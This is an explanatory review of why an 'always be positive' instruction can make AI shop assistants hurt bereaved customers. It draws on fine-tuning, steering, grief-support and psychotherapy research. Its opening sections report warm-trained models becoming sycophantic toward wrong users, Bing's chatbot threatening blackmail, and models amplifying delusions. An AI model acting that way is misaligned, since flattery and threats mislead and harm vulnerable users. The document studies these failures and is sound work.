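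The warm models also became more willing to agree with people who were wrong, although nobody had put this in the training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language often appears where people soften or avoid the truth, so a model that learns the language may learn the habit too. They also suggest that people who rated answers during the models' earlier training may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Training a trait can therefore produce unwanted habits, and the trait may still not appear in situations that the examples did not cover.

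A company that trains a model to be cheerful on many kinds of everyday requests may therefore find that it is cheerful with mourners too. If the company then adds a little training on bereavement, the correction may hold only for messages that resemble the new examples. The experiments behind this inference used different models and measured different things, so it would need to be tested directly.

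Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of people who are warm but honest when they disagree, such as skilled therapists, which might keep warmth from turning into agreement. The results of training with reasons suggest that such examples would work better if the replies also explained why honesty was kind in that case.

### Steering a model towards a trait

Researchers can also change a model's manner without retraining it, through a method called steering. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Researchers find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait and add it to the activations while the model writes.

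Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, found directions for eight harmful habits in replies to people seeking support. For each habit they wrote pairs of contrasting prompts, one to bring it out and one to suppress it, and had the model answer 40 questions several times. They averaged the activations over the answers that showed the habit, did the same for the answers that did not, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, *v*. The model then writes with altered activations:

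*h*(steered) = *h*(original) + *αv*

Here *h* is the activations at one layer and *α* is the strength of the push. A positive *α* moves the model towards the trait and a negative *α* away from it.

This method comes from earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents them as a way to monitor and control these traits, which can change unexpectedly. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. In a later study of several open-weight models, Anthropic describes normally professional models that begin to behave erratically and amplify users' delusions. A developer worried about such lapses has reason to push a model constantly towards a pleasant, steady manner.

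Chia and colleagues steered three fairly small models towards the harmful habits so that they could study harmful conversations without waiting for real ones. They gave the models about 2,000 messages, most from people in some kind of mental health crisis. The steered models gave more harmful replies than the unsteered ones in every category of message, including those that involved no crisis.

At a strength of 2.0, steering a model towards even a single trait made some replies incoherent, because it moved the activations outside their usual range. Chia and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only the part of each vector that lay within the range they had observed on 500 varied prompts.

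A constant push resembles a blanket mandate because *v* and *α* stay the same whatever the user writes. If the shop steered its assistant towards cheerfulness, it would apply the same push to a reply about a lost password and to one about a dead mother. In one way this is stricter than the written rule, because a model can interpret "always be positive" according to its purpose and make an exception, while a vector has no purpose for it to interpret. The customer's message still affects the reply, since the model's own activations remain in the sum, and a weak push might leave room for a gentle answer, though a strong one would leave less.

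A developer could also make the push conditional. The software would compare the activations from the customer's message with a direction for bereavement and set *α* to zero when they matched closely enough. This has the same weaknesses as a written exception for bereavement, but a developer could adjust the threshold and count how many bereaved customers the software missed and how many others it flagged by mistake. The shop probably could not do any of this itself, because steering requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies that rent out models do not normally provide.

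### A direct test of "always be positive"

None of these experiments both varied an "always be positive" instruction and scored replies to grief. Ibrahim and colleagues put instructions about tone into system prompts but scored factual answers. Chia and colleagues scored replies to people in distress but steered models towards harmful habits of support rather than cheerfulness.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would write sets of nearly identical messages to a shop. One customer cancels an order without giving a reason, another mentions that their mother has died, and another writes only that they won't be needing the cot any more. Each set would also need decoys, such as a customer whose phone has died. The researchers would then send every message to several models under different system prompts:

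| System prompt | What it would help to find out |
|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | How the model replies by default |
| "Be positive" | What a request for cheerfulness changes |
| "Always be positive" | What the word "always" adds |
| "Always be positive unless the customer mentions a death" | Which messages a written exception catches |
| "Be positive so that customers feel looked after", with a line on bad news | Whether a stated purpose works better than an exception |

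Each model would need to answer every message many times, because its replies vary. Bereaved people would judge whether each reply dismissed or minimised the loss or made unrealistic promises, without knowing which instruction had produced it. The researchers would check separately that the model had cancelled the order and had not offered condolences for a phone. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned for cheerfulness would show whether a model drops a tone less readily when it has been trained to use it than when it has only been instructed to.

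The shop manager could use the results to decide what to change. If "always be positive" produced no more hurtful replies than no instruction, and those replies were good, the models would already be making the exception. If the replies went wrong only for the cot, the models would be failing to recognise the loss, and a better-worded rule might not help much. If bereaved customers got cheerful replies even without a tone instruction, the cause would be the model's trained persona, and deleting the rule would not be enough.

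## What bereaved people say helps and hurts

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have asked bereaved people to judge attempts at comfort by relatives, friends, colleagues and clergy. These attempts often went wrong in ways that resemble a chatbot's misplaced "have a wonderful day".

For *Social Support for the Bereaved* (1986), Lehman, Ellard and Wortman asked 94 bereaved people which attempts at support had helped and which had not. The helpful kinds people mentioned most often were contact with someone who had been through something similar and chances to express their feelings. The most common unhelpful ones were advice and encouragement to recover.

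Lehman and colleagues also asked 100 people in a control group what they would say or do for a bereaved person. To the researchers' surprise, most answers were of the helpful kind. People apparently know how to comfort a mourner when the situation is hypothetical. In *Beyond the Myths of Coping with Loss*, a review of bereavement research, Wortman and Boerner add that hurtful remarks come more often from relatives and close friends than from casual acquaintances. Perhaps those closest to a mourner find the distress hardest to watch and most want it to stop.

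A language model could show the same gap for a different reason. It might give a user sensible advice on writing to a bereaved friend, and still send a bereaved customer a cheerful sign-off because its system prompt includes the rule "always be positive".

### Remarks that hurt

For *Consoling the Bereaved*, Calderwood and Alberton (2022) interviewed 20 bereaved parents and 11 people who provide services to such parents in Windsor, Ontario. All of them mentioned the "stupid" or "insensitive" things people say, though the parents knew that the speakers meant well. For *Micro-sociological Analysis of Social Support Following Traumatic Bereavement*, Dyregrov interviewed 69 parents who had lost a child to suicide, an accident or sudden infant death syndrome. Their friends and relatives had supported them, but most had also met some unhelpful responses or did not get support they had expected.

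The same kinds of remark come up again and again:

| Kind of remark | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bright side | "You can have another baby." | Calderwood and Alberton |
| Minimising the loss | "You had so many good years together." | Wortman and Boerner |
| Urging recovery | "It's been six months, aren't you better yet?" | Calderwood and Alberton |
| Claiming to know the feeling | "I know how you feel—I lost my second cousin." | Wortman and Boerner |
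| Explaining the death | "God wanted another angel." | Calderwood and Alberton |
| Giving advice | "You should consider getting a dog." | Wortman and Boerner |
| Blocking the feeling | "Crying won't bring him back." | Wortman and Boerner |

Sentences that begin with "at least" usually offer a bright side. The grief-support site What's Your Grief explains in *The Case for Unscripted Grief Support* that it has largely stopped telling people what not to say to mourners, but it still advises against "at least". Such sentences tend to minimise the loss by looking for a silver lining when one feels irrelevant. A ban on the phrase would not catch "You had so many good years together", which makes the same point.

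Most of these remarks are positive, or are meant to be. An assistant told to be positive would have little reason to avoid them, except perhaps "Crying won't bring him back".

### Silence about the death

The largest of these surveys shows that saying nothing can also hurt. In *What is good grief support?*, Cacciatore, Thieleman and colleagues (2021) asked 372 grieving adults open-ended questions in an anonymous online survey in January 2020. Three quarters had lost a child. Thirty-six percent rated the support they had received since the death as excellent or good, 27 percent as adequate and 38 percent as poor or very poor.

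Of the 330 people who described unsupportive behaviour, 34 percent mentioned failures of emotional support, such as platitudes, judgement or attempts to hurry their grief. But 63 percent mentioned missing acts of care, such as nobody checking on them, people changing the subject, or friends behaving as though the dead person had never existed. The shop assistant's silence about the mother's death is another example of missing care.

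When Cacciatore and colleagues asked bereaved people which actions had felt supportive, 59 percent of those who answered described emotional support, such as listening, being present and not trying to fix anything. Sixty-two percent described acts of care, such as a card that arrived months later. Practical help came up in 13 percent of answers and information in none. Many respondents wanted others to talk about the person who had died and to use the name. One said, "SAY HIS NAME. He existed."

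One respondent hoped for people who would accept "the new sad, grieving me" and not make them feel they had to wear a mask. A mourner who is met with constant cheer may learn to pretend to be cheerful too, as the teenager in Cirasola and colleagues' study hid her feelings from her therapist.

Respondents were most satisfied with the support they got from pets. Of the 248 who had animals, 89 percent were satisfied with that support, compared with 52 percent for friends and 40 percent for family. One explained that a dog can't speak, so "they're not saying the right or wrong thing". But "You should consider getting a dog" is on the list of hurtful remarks. Getting a dog may be a good idea, but it hurts to have someone else prescribe it.

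### Person-centredness

Person-centredness, a measure used by communication researchers, explains much of this pattern. It is the degree to which a message acknowledges another person's feelings and helps them explore those feelings. A message low in person-centredness dismisses the feelings or tells the person what to do about them. A moderately person-centred one expresses sympathy or offers a kind thought without going into the feelings. A highly person-centred one recognises particular feelings, treats them as reasonable and leaves room for the person to say more.

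Here is one condolence at each level, from a friend to the customer with the cardigan:

- **Low:** "Sorry to hear about your mum. At least she had a good long life! Try to keep busy and remember the happy times."
- **Moderate:** "I'm so sorry about your mum. I'm thinking of you this week."
- **High:** "I'm so sorry about your mum. You'd already bought her birthday present, and I can imagine that makes this week even harder. I'd love to hear about her whenever you feel like talking, and there's no rush."

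The low version is the most positive of the three. It is also friendly, so somebody could write it without noticing anything wrong.

Bereaved people's ratings mostly follow this scale. Calderwood and Alberton summarise a 2008 study by Rack, Burleson and colleagues, in which 105 bereaved young adults judged advice and attempts to minimise their feelings as generally unhelpful. They found it helpful when people were present, were willing to listen and expressed care. In *Bereaved adolescents’ evaluations of the helpfulness of support-intended statements* (2007), Servaty-Seib and Burleson asked 114 bereaved adolescents to rate the helpfulness of 14 ways of comforting someone, and coded each one for person-centredness. They found a strong positive correlation between person-centredness and helpfulness.

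Their ratings also varied a good deal with how much support they felt they had in general, so the same wording may strike a well-supported teenager differently from a lonely one.

More recent work suggests that a comforter need not be as person-centred as possible. *The Role of Person-Centered Messages, Parallel Disclosures, and Reactance When Communicating Support* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment and an online one, both about the death of a parent. Participants judged moderately person-centred messages to be as effective as highly person-centred ones, and more effective than those low in person-centredness.

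Messages low in person-centredness provoked more reactance, the resistance people feel when somebody seems to be limiting their freedom. A mourner who hears "try to keep busy" may feel that the speaker is telling them how to grieve. In the experiments, this perceived threat to freedom helped to explain why less person-centred messages improved people's feelings less and led them to think worse of the speaker. If chatbots have the same effect, a shop's cheerful reply could hurt the customer and lose the shop some goodwill.

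The experiments also varied whether the speaker mentioned a bereavement of their own. The effect depended on when they mentioned it and on how person-centred the rest of the message was. This doesn't apply to a shop's AI assistant, because it has never been bereaved and should not pretend otherwise.

Moderate messages may also suit a shop because it has no close relationship with the mourner. *Perceived effectiveness of grief comforting messages moderated by closeness*, a doctoral dissertation, hypothesises that in such cases they can work better than highly person-centred ones. This is plausible, since few customers would want a retailer's software to explore their feelings about a birthday present. "I'm so sorry about your mum. I've cancelled the order, and your refund is on its way" would probably be enough.

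### The same cheer on different people

Cheering up does work on some people. Pacific Standard's *Your Gloomy Friends Don't Want Cheering Up* describes six experiments, published in 2014, in which Marigold and other psychologists compared two ways of responding to young adults' problems. Positive reframing means reassuring the person that the event will help them grow, that things will very likely improve and that the problem is minor. Negative validation means conveying that their bad feelings are understandable.

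Optimism could lift the spirits of people who were already inclined to it. People with low self-esteem did not want it, and preferred understanding.

Positive reframing overlaps with incongruent positivity, because calling a problem minor minimises it and promising improvement can be unrealistic. Yet the same words could comfort one listener and irritate another, so the harm depends on more than the words. A shop manager who enjoys being cheered up could read the assistant's cheerful replies and see nothing wrong with them.

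Marigold's participants were dealing with the problems of young adults, such as failed exams. "This will help you grow" is a stranger thing to say about a death, and people who respond well to it after an exam might not do so after losing a parent. A chatbot also seldom has any information about a user's self-esteem, and without it, acknowledging the feeling seems safer.

### Laughter and relief

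Mourners are not always sad, and a model should not treat them as though they were. Wortman and Boerner describe a study of parents who had lost a baby to sudden infant death syndrome. The interviewers did not want to ask how often the parents had felt happy in the past week, but when they did, three weeks after the death, the parents reported positive feelings as often as negative ones. By three months, positive feelings were more common.

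Wortman and Boerner also describe a study in which Bonanno and Keltner filmed people talking about their relationship with a husband or wife who had died six months earlier. The researchers coded the participants' faces for genuine laughs and smiles, which involve the muscles around the eyes. Most participants showed positive emotion, and those who did had less grief 14 and 25 months after the death.

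Keltner and Bonanno (1997) write in *A study of laughter and dissociation* that laughter may help mourners by putting some distance between them and their distress and by improving their relations with other people. Observers who saw recordings of the participants responded more favourably to those who laughed or smiled, and found them healthier and less frustrating. Coifman and Bonanno (2010) similarly note that mourners who felt and expressed more negative emotion in the early months tended to grieve for longer, while those with more positive emotion tended to grieve for less time.

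This supports "always be positive" much less than it seems to. The mourners in these studies laughed without being told to look on the bright side, often while remembering the person they had lost. It is also unclear whether laughing helped them cope, because people who are coping well have more reason to laugh.

Who offers the positivity seems to matter a great deal. *The Boundaries of Minimization as a Technique for Improving Affect* (2014) contrasts two lines of earlier research, one finding that people can ease their own bad feelings by playing down a threat, and the other that having someone else play it down does more harm than good. Wortman and Boerner also mention signs that survivors of traumatic losses resent being told to find something good in what happened, and that this can leave them feeling inadequate and ashamed. A chatbot can agree with a daughter who says "at least she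 isn't in pain any more", but it shouldn't be the first to say it.

The research counts just as strongly against a rule that AI models always sound solemn. In one study that Wortman and Boerner cite, 49 percent of elderly widows and widowers had no depression two months after their partner's death. Some people feel relief, perhaps after years of caring for a dying relative or living with an abusive one. Telling them "You must miss him terribly" can make them feel guilty. Hospice Foundation of America's *Supporting a friend or loved one* advises people not to be afraid to laugh with a mourner.

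Children are also expected to be sad after a death. The title of *Why Are You Happy if Your Dad Died?* (2026), a study of bereaved pupils' social experiences at school, illustrates this expectation. A model would make a similar mistake if it answered a funny story about somebody's late father with another "I'm so sorry for your loss."

How a person dies affects how likely the bereaved are to be highly distressed. Wortman and Boerner describe a study of parents whose child had died violently, in which more than 80 percent of mothers and 60 percent of fathers rated themselves highly distressed four months later. Even in this group, a substantial minority of fathers did not report high distress.

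### Moving between loss and daily life

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model gives a reason why neither cheerfulness nor solemnity works as a fixed setting. As Wortman and Boerner explain it, mourners alternate between two kinds of coping:

- **Loss-oriented coping** means attending to the loss itself, for instance by going through photographs or crying over a song.
- **Restoration-oriented coping** means dealing with everyday life and with what the death has changed in it, for instance by learning to do the accounts that a husband always did.

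Focusing on the loss and focusing on daily life each have costs if they go on too long, and switching between them limits those costs. Most people concentrate on the loss at first and gradually turn more towards daily life. Diminich and Bonanno (2014) describe the model as an attempt to integrate findings that older theories could not easily explain, including findings on positive emotion. The older view held that mourners must "work through" their grief by confronting it.

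The evidence for that older view is thin. One study that Wortman and Boerner discuss followed widows and widowers for two years. Widows who had confronted their loss did no better than those who had not. Widowers who had confronted it were less depressed, but only on two of the five measures of confrontation.

Calderwood and Alberton's interviews fit the dual process model, although the interviews were not designed to test it. Parents who had gone back to work said that the routine and their colleagues' company helped. Yet the remarks that hurt included "When are you going back to work?" and "Well get involved in something." One parent said that other people's attempts to distract them worked, but not always. Presumably it depended on whether the parent wanted a distraction just then.

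The customer with the cardigan is probably doing both kinds of coping at once. Cancelling the order is an everyday chore the death created, but explaining why means mentioning her mother. A cheerful reply addresses only the chore, while a long, sorrowful one would keep her on the subject of her mother's death when she may be trying to get through a list of cancellations. One sentence of sympathy followed by the refund allows for either kind of coping.

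If a mourner wrote again an hour later to ask about delivery times for a pair of shoes, she might not want a second condolence. A mourner's needs can change during a conversation, so the model cannot choose a tone for all of it from one message.

### Religion and culture

Mourners react differently to explanations that invoke God. Parents in Calderwood and Alberton's study objected to "It was God's will" and to "God never gives you anything that you can't handle." But in *Does God Matter?*, Wilkum and MacGeorge (2010) asked 312 students to imagine that a grandparent had died and to evaluate messages of comfort. The students rated messages with some kinds of religious language as better, or at least no worse. The parents had lost children, and divine purpose is perhaps harder to accept in a child's death than in a grandparent's. Wilkum and MacGeorge suggest that comforters consider how religious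 the mourner is, which a chatbot usually can't know unless the user mentions it.

Calderwood and Alberton also read 170 Hallmark sympathy cards to look for the source of the hurtful remarks. The cards contained almost no advice, but they described grief as a short period of sadness that leads, with time, to healing and peace. The word "time" appeared 77 times and "love" 104 times, while "death" and "died" never appeared. A culture whose cards describe grief this way may encourage people to ask a mourner after six months whether they are better yet.

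Other cultures expect different behaviour from mourners. In Teachers College's *Laughing in the Face of Death*, Bonanno notes that Balinese mourners smile and laugh during funerals, that the Hopi encourage the bereaved to cry alone, and that some Hindu mourning involves open weeping and shrieking. Bonanno thinks American culture has "an unfortunate suspicion of laughter". These examples show that no single manner is right for mourning everywhere, but they are quick sketches of large groups, and a model that adjusted its tone to a customer's surname would soon offend someone.

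The surveys provide little evidence about mourners in most of the world. In Cacciatore and colleagues' sample, 91 percent of respondents were women and 91 percent were white. Their wish to hear the dead person's name may be widely shared, but some mourners might find hearing it intrusive.

### Liking a message and being helped by it

Most of this evidence depends on memory. In Cacciatore and colleagues' survey, 43 percent of respondents were recalling a death from more than five years earlier. People remember striking remarks and forget bland ones, so the surveys can show which kinds of remark mourners remember but not how often people make them. The respondents also came to the survey through social media and bereavement organisations, which probably attract people with more painful experiences.

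Relying on people's memories also makes it hard to separate cause from effect. *God Doesn't Make Mistakes* examined the messages that 172 people remembered getting from relatives after a death in the family, and linked the type of message to their grief and adjustment. Thoughtless remarks might have deepened some people's grief, but people in deep grief might also be more likely to remember such remarks.

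Rating studies avoid this problem by presenting everyone with the same messages. But they measure what people think of a message, which can differ from how it affects them. *How Do Qualities of Supportive Conversations Affect Heart Rate Variability* (2024) monitored heart rate variability, a sign of how the body handles stress, in 69 young adults who had lost a parent as they talked about the death with trained conversation partners. The partners gave support at different levels of person-centredness.

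Those who received highly person-centred support recovered from the stress faster than those who received moderate or low support. The later experiments had found no difference in how effective people thought moderately and highly person-centred messages were. Both results can be right, because a mourner may be equally content with either reply and still calm down sooner after the more attentive one.

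This difference hardly matters for a shop, since people don't go there to recover from stress, but it matters more for an assistant that people turn to for comfort. A company that chose its model's tone from user ratings of its replies could settle for one that users like just as much but that helps them less. Still, recovery after a single conversation is a modest outcome, and it is not the same as grieving less a year later.

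Evidence on longer-term outcomes is mixed. Wortman and Boerner cite research in which people became more depressed over time if they wanted to talk about their loss and others prevented them. But *A systematic review of studies describing the influence of informal social support* (Scott, Pitman and colleagues, 2020) found no consistent benefit from such support among people bereaved by sudden or violent deaths. In one study of 308 people, how much support they felt they had did not predict who was in the group with prolonged grief.

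*Matching response to need* (2019) points out that support can even add to a mourner's distress, and *Family support after a family member’s suicide* (2025) notes that the value of support depends on how well it fits what the person needs. Therapy studies can follow people over many sessions, so they can better show whether a helper's manner changes how those people fare.

Practical help may deserve more credit than mourners give it. Respondents to Cacciatore and colleagues' survey mentioned it far less often than emotional support. But in a study of 47 people that Scott and colleagues include, satisfaction with physical assistance was the only significant predictor of lower anxiety six months later, even after the researchers accounted for the need for advice and assistance. The sample was small, and cancelling a cardigan order is only a minor form of help. Still, the shop's assistant should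 not make a grieving customer read three paragraphs of condolence before finding out whether the refund has gone through.

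## Therapy studies of rigid technique, rupture and repair

Psychotherapy researchers often have recordings of whole sessions and know how the clients fared afterwards, so they can examine what happens when a therapist keeps to a prescribed method after it has stopped suiting the client.

### Pressing the method harder

The closest clinical parallel to a blanket tone rule comes from cognitive therapy for depression. The therapist helps a client notice thoughts that feed their low mood, test whether those thoughts are true and look for other ways to see the situation. *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues, 1996) studied 30 clients who had about 15 sessions each over 12 weeks. Half also took an antidepressant. The four therapists had at least eight years' experience but were new to cognitive therapy, and they followed its standard manual.

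The researchers picked one session per client at random from the fourth to the seventh. Trained raters then scored three ten-minute extracts from it for three things:

- **Alliance:** how strong the working alliance between client and therapist was.
- **Experiencing:** how far the client attended to their own feelings, as opposed to describing outside events.
- **Focus on technique:** how often the therapist pointed out that one part of the client's inner life or behaviour affected another, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed."

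The researchers compared these scores with the clients' condition at the end of treatment, allowing for how ill they had been at the start and whether they took medication. An asterisk marks the correlations that were statistically significant:

| Scored in the session | Depression, client's own report | Depression, interviewer's rating | General functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | −.42* | −.59* | .45* |
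| Experiencing | −.47* | −.32 | .20 |
| Focus on technique | .26 | .44* | −.26 |

Clients with a better alliance ended up less depressed and functioning better. Clients whose therapists focused most on the treatment's central technique ended up more depressed in the interviewer's rating. This surprised the researchers, because an earlier, smaller study had suggested the opposite. The link between technique and depression disappeared when they accounted for the alliance, so they went back to examine the sessions.

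The researchers examined the 15 sessions that focused most on technique. In nine of these, the alliance was below average, and clients complained about the therapy, avoided its tasks or stopped responding. The therapists addressed these problems directly but did not look for their source. In eight of the nine sessions, they returned to discussing the role of the client's thoughts.

One client had seen her husband driving with another woman in the car. She was very upset and wanted to talk about how much it hurt. The therapist kept trying to fit her story into the therapy's model, in which situations lead to thoughts and thoughts lead to feelings, and then focused on her thoughts about her husband's unfaithfulness as the cause of her sadness and rage. She insisted that her thoughts and feelings were justified and tried again to talk about what had happened. The therapist returned to the model,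 and when she objected, that seemed to lead the therapist to explain it again.

In two of the sessions, the strain itself became the topic, for instance because the client was hostile to the therapist. The therapists treated this as one more distorted thought to correct, because the manual advised them to answer opposition by challenging the client's distorted views of the therapy. Under such a rule, any objection to the method gives the therapist another reason to apply it. "Always be positive" can have the same effect. If the customer with the cardigan writes, "Did you even read what I said?", an assistant that follows the rule strictly will thank them warmly for the feedback instead of answering the complaint.

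The ninth session comes even closer to misplaced cheer. The therapist urged a reluctant client to apply for certain jobs and, when he held back, pointed out how much better he would feel with more money. The client then became less responsive.

But in the other six sessions, where the alliance was above average, the same technique caused no trouble. Clients joined in and argued with the therapist about whether a particular thought was true, without disputing that it was worth examining. In five of the six, the therapist also worked on what the client could do, often about a difficult relationship. The therapist did this often in only one of the nine strained sessions.

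Castonguay and colleagues consider several explanations. The therapists may have followed the manual more rigidly than they would have outside a trial, or its advice on strained alliances may have been poor. Examining thoughts may also be the wrong approach to a real event such as infidelity. This last explanation matters most for grief. The thought "she's gone and I miss her" is true, though a mourner may also have false beliefs that need correcting, such as guilt over an illness nobody could have prevented.

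### The same patients, a different result

Alliance may correlate with recovery because working well with a therapist helps clients recover, or because clients who already feel better find it easier to work with their therapist. Castonguay and colleagues compared the alliance in one session with depression at the end of treatment, so they could not separate improvement before that session from improvement after it.

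Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand (1999) did separate the two in *The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change*. They analysed 25 patients from the same trial, who had filled in a depression questionnaire before every session. Raters scored the second session, and the researchers looked at what predicted improvement from then on.

The alliance did not predict improvement (*r* = −.27, in the unexpected direction but not significant). The more "concrete" technique a therapist used in the second session, however, the more the patient improved afterwards (*r* = .39). Concrete technique is the specific, problem-focused part of cognitive therapy, which includes setting an agenda for the session and keeping to it.

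There was also slight evidence that improvement comes before a good alliance. Patients who had already improved tended to have a better alliance in weeks seven to nine, but the result fell just short of statistical significance, and the link was weak in the last three weeks.

In one paper from this trial the alliance predicts recovery, and in the other technique does. The two teams used different sessions, measured the alliance on different scales, and counted different things as technique. Feeley and colleagues separately scored "abstract" technique, which covered general discussion of cognitive therapy and of the patient's broad beliefs. It had almost no relation to later improvement (*r* = .06). Repeatedly explaining why the method is right is closer to abstract technique than to practical work such as setting an agenda. Practical, structured work may therefore help clients while arguing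 for the method does not, which would fit both papers. But this explanation comes after the results, and the samples are small.

The later analysis weakens the claim that a poor alliance hindered the clients' progress. It casts less doubt on the descriptions of the sessions, which clearly show the client objecting, the therapist repeating the explanation, and the client then objecting more strongly. A therapist can also make a session worse without affecting how depressed the client is two months later.

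The descriptions have a weakness too, because the researchers selected these sessions to explain a correlation they had already found. They also tested whether a focus on technique was associated with worse outcomes when the alliance was weak. The result was not significant (*p* = .13), but they note that 30 clients were probably too few to detect such an effect.

### Adding repair to the manual

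If the manual's advice on strained alliances was the problem, replacing that advice should help. *Integrative Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Schut and colleagues, 2004) kept the manual for ordinary work but gave therapists a different way to respond when the alliance was strained.

The therapists were seven graduate students with no previous training in cognitive therapy for depression. They watched for signs of a rupture during the session, and they also read a questionnaire about the therapist's empathy that clients filled in after each one. When they found signs of trouble, they set the technique aside and did the following:

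1. They invited the client to talk about what might have gone wrong.
2. They responded with empathy to the client's feelings about the therapist or the therapy.
3. They looked for some truth in the client's criticism, even if it seemed unfair. The psychiatrist David Burns, who developed this method, calls it disarming.

A therapist working with the woman who had seen her husband might have disarmed the criticism by admitting, "You wanted to tell me how much it hurt, and I kept steering you back to your thoughts." The therapist then returned to cognitive therapy, using either the same technique or another from the manual.

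The researchers assigned 28 depressed people alternately to this treatment or to a waiting list. Eleven in the treatment group and ten on the waiting list remained for the analysis. The average score on the self-report scale, where higher scores mean more depression, fell from 27.4 to 4.8 in the treatment group and from 27.5 to 17.5 on the waiting list. None of the 11 treated clients still met the criteria for major depression, while five of the ten who had waited still did.

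These are large differences, but ordinary cognitive therapy also works better than waiting, so the trial cannot show how much the repair steps contributed. Castonguay and colleagues also compared their results with those of 37 people who completed ordinary cognitive therapy in a well-known American trial, where the average score fell from 26.8 to 10.8. They warn against reading much into this comparison because their clients were better educated and more often married, and their therapists had weekly supervision. They also left out one client because her therapist did not follow the protocol. That therapist had done hardly any cognitive therapy and had failed to address several ruptures.

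The trial needed a follow-up that compared cognitive therapy with and without the repair steps. Researchers have since run a randomised pilot comparison of the integrative treatment. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, write that several studies have shown a benefit from adapting therapy to the moment in this way. However, the repair steps have not yet been tested in a large trial of their own.

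### What the meta-analyses compare

In 2011, Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter's *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* pooled three studies with 148 patients and found that episodes of rupture and repair were associated with better outcomes (*r* = .24). Eubanks, Muran and Safran's 2018 meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,314 patients found a moderate correlation of .29, with a plausible range from .10 to .47. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*, a review, reports that neither the type of therapy nor the way researchers measured ruptures affected this result.

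The meaning of this result depends heavily on whom these patients were compared with, and two sources describe the comparison group differently. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), a handbook chapter that presents the same figures, says the other patients had ruptures that nobody repaired. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), a summary for people who treat addiction, says they had either unresolved ruptures or no ruptures. It also raises the "intriguing possibility" that a repaired rupture does clients more good than an untroubled relationship.

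The chapter's comparison cannot show that a repaired rupture is better than no rupture, because it leaves out people who had no rupture. If some studies did include such people, they grouped them with patients whose ruptures were never repaired, who could have lowered the group's average. The chapter therefore doesn't support a company that wants to claim its chatbot can hurt people and then help them more by apologising.

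Babl and colleagues approached the matter from the other side and asked whether ruptures go with worse outcomes. They do, with a correlation of −.21 across four studies and 301 clients. The analysis did not cover repair, so it cannot settle the matter either. Two invented sets of results show why. The figures are average points of improvement on a depression scale:

| Clients | First invented set | Second invented set |
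|---|---|---|
| No rupture | 12 | 10 |
| Rupture, then repair | 10 | 12 |
| Rupture, no repair | 4 | 4 |

In both sets, clients with repaired ruptures do better than those with unrepaired ones, as in the 2018 meta-analysis. If half of all ruptures are repaired, clients with ruptures improve by an average of 7 points in the first set and 8 in the second. Both averages are lower than those for clients without ruptures, as Babl and colleagues found. The published averages therefore fit both sets, even though clients with repaired ruptures do worse than clients without ruptures in the first set and better in the second.

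Only a direct comparison between people with repaired ruptures and people with none could decide this, and it would be hard to carry out. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019), by one of the field's founders, reviews how common ruptures are. When researchers rely on clients' questionnaires, they find a rupture in 25 to 68 percent of cases. When trained observers rate the recordings, they find signs of withdrawal in every session, so by their standard nobody would be left for the group without ruptures.

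Muran questions whether the clients' questionnaires measure the alliance or only compliance, since an early study found that people whose difficulty was being too friendly and submissive reported better alliances at the start of therapy. Some clients may therefore report no rupture out of politeness.

Babl and colleagues' figure also calls for caution because it rests on only four studies. Another 23 met their other criteria but did not report the necessary statistic. One of the four, on a treatment programme for sex offenders, found no link. Another, with 44 young people who had borderline personality disorder, found some results in the opposite direction. Those who had more ruptures in the fifteenth session tended to show more improvement in their interpersonal problems (*r* = .30).

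This small study is weak evidence that late ruptures are a healthy sign. They went with better results on one outcome, perhaps because these clients had learned to disagree with someone, but also with less improvement in the symptoms of the disorder (*r* = −.43). Early and mid-treatment ruptures went with worse results on both outcomes.

The direction of cause is uncertain here too. Clients who are not getting better have more reason to be unhappy with their therapist, so poor progress may lead to ruptures. Repair may also be easier with clients who are already doing well. Drug and Alcohol Findings acknowledges this but still advises therapists to act as though repair helps. That seems sensible, since asking a client what went wrong has little downside.

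Studies that train therapists in repair are a better test of cause, because researchers decide who gets the training. The 2018 meta-analysis pooled six such studies, with 276 trainees. Patients of the trained therapists did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (*r* = .11, with a plausible range from −.09 to .30). The effect was stronger in brief treatments, in training close to cognitive behavioural therapy, and where fewer patients had personality disorders, but with only six studies these differences are tentative. An earlier meta-analysis had found a benefit. Repair could still help patients even if the training doesn't, since training may fail to change what therapists do, but the evidence for repair remains mostly correlational.

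### How raters recognise a rupture and its repair

Much of this research uses the 3RS, a manual for coding ruptures and repair strategies. Raters note specific behaviours, called markers. *Mentalization-based treatment versus bona fide treatment for patients with borderline personality disorder*, a trial protocol, describes a version with seven markers of withdrawal, seven of confrontation and ten repair strategies.

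Muran's markers of withdrawal are denial, minimal answers, abstract talk, storytelling or changing the subject, appeasing the therapist, showing feelings that do not match the story, and self-criticism or hopelessness. In confrontation, the client may complain about the therapist, the therapy, its practical arrangements or the lack of progress. They may also reject the therapist's suggestions, defend themselves or try to control the session.

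Besides counting markers and strategies, raters judge on a five-point scale how much each one affected the alliance and how well the therapist and client repaired the ruptures. In the 2022 version of the manual, which Cirasola and colleagues used, the lowest repair score means that the alliance got worse. Raters also score the therapist for withdrawal and confrontation.

That version lists nine repair strategies for the therapist in four groups. The older count is ten because it separates links to the client's relationship with the therapist from links to the client's other relationships. In the invented examples below, the client's mother has died. During the week of the funeral, the therapist asked for a list of happy memories, and the client arrives without it and says very little.

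| Group | Strategy | What the therapist might say |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the rupture | Invite thoughts and feelings | "You've gone quiet since I mentioned the list. How did you feel about it?" |
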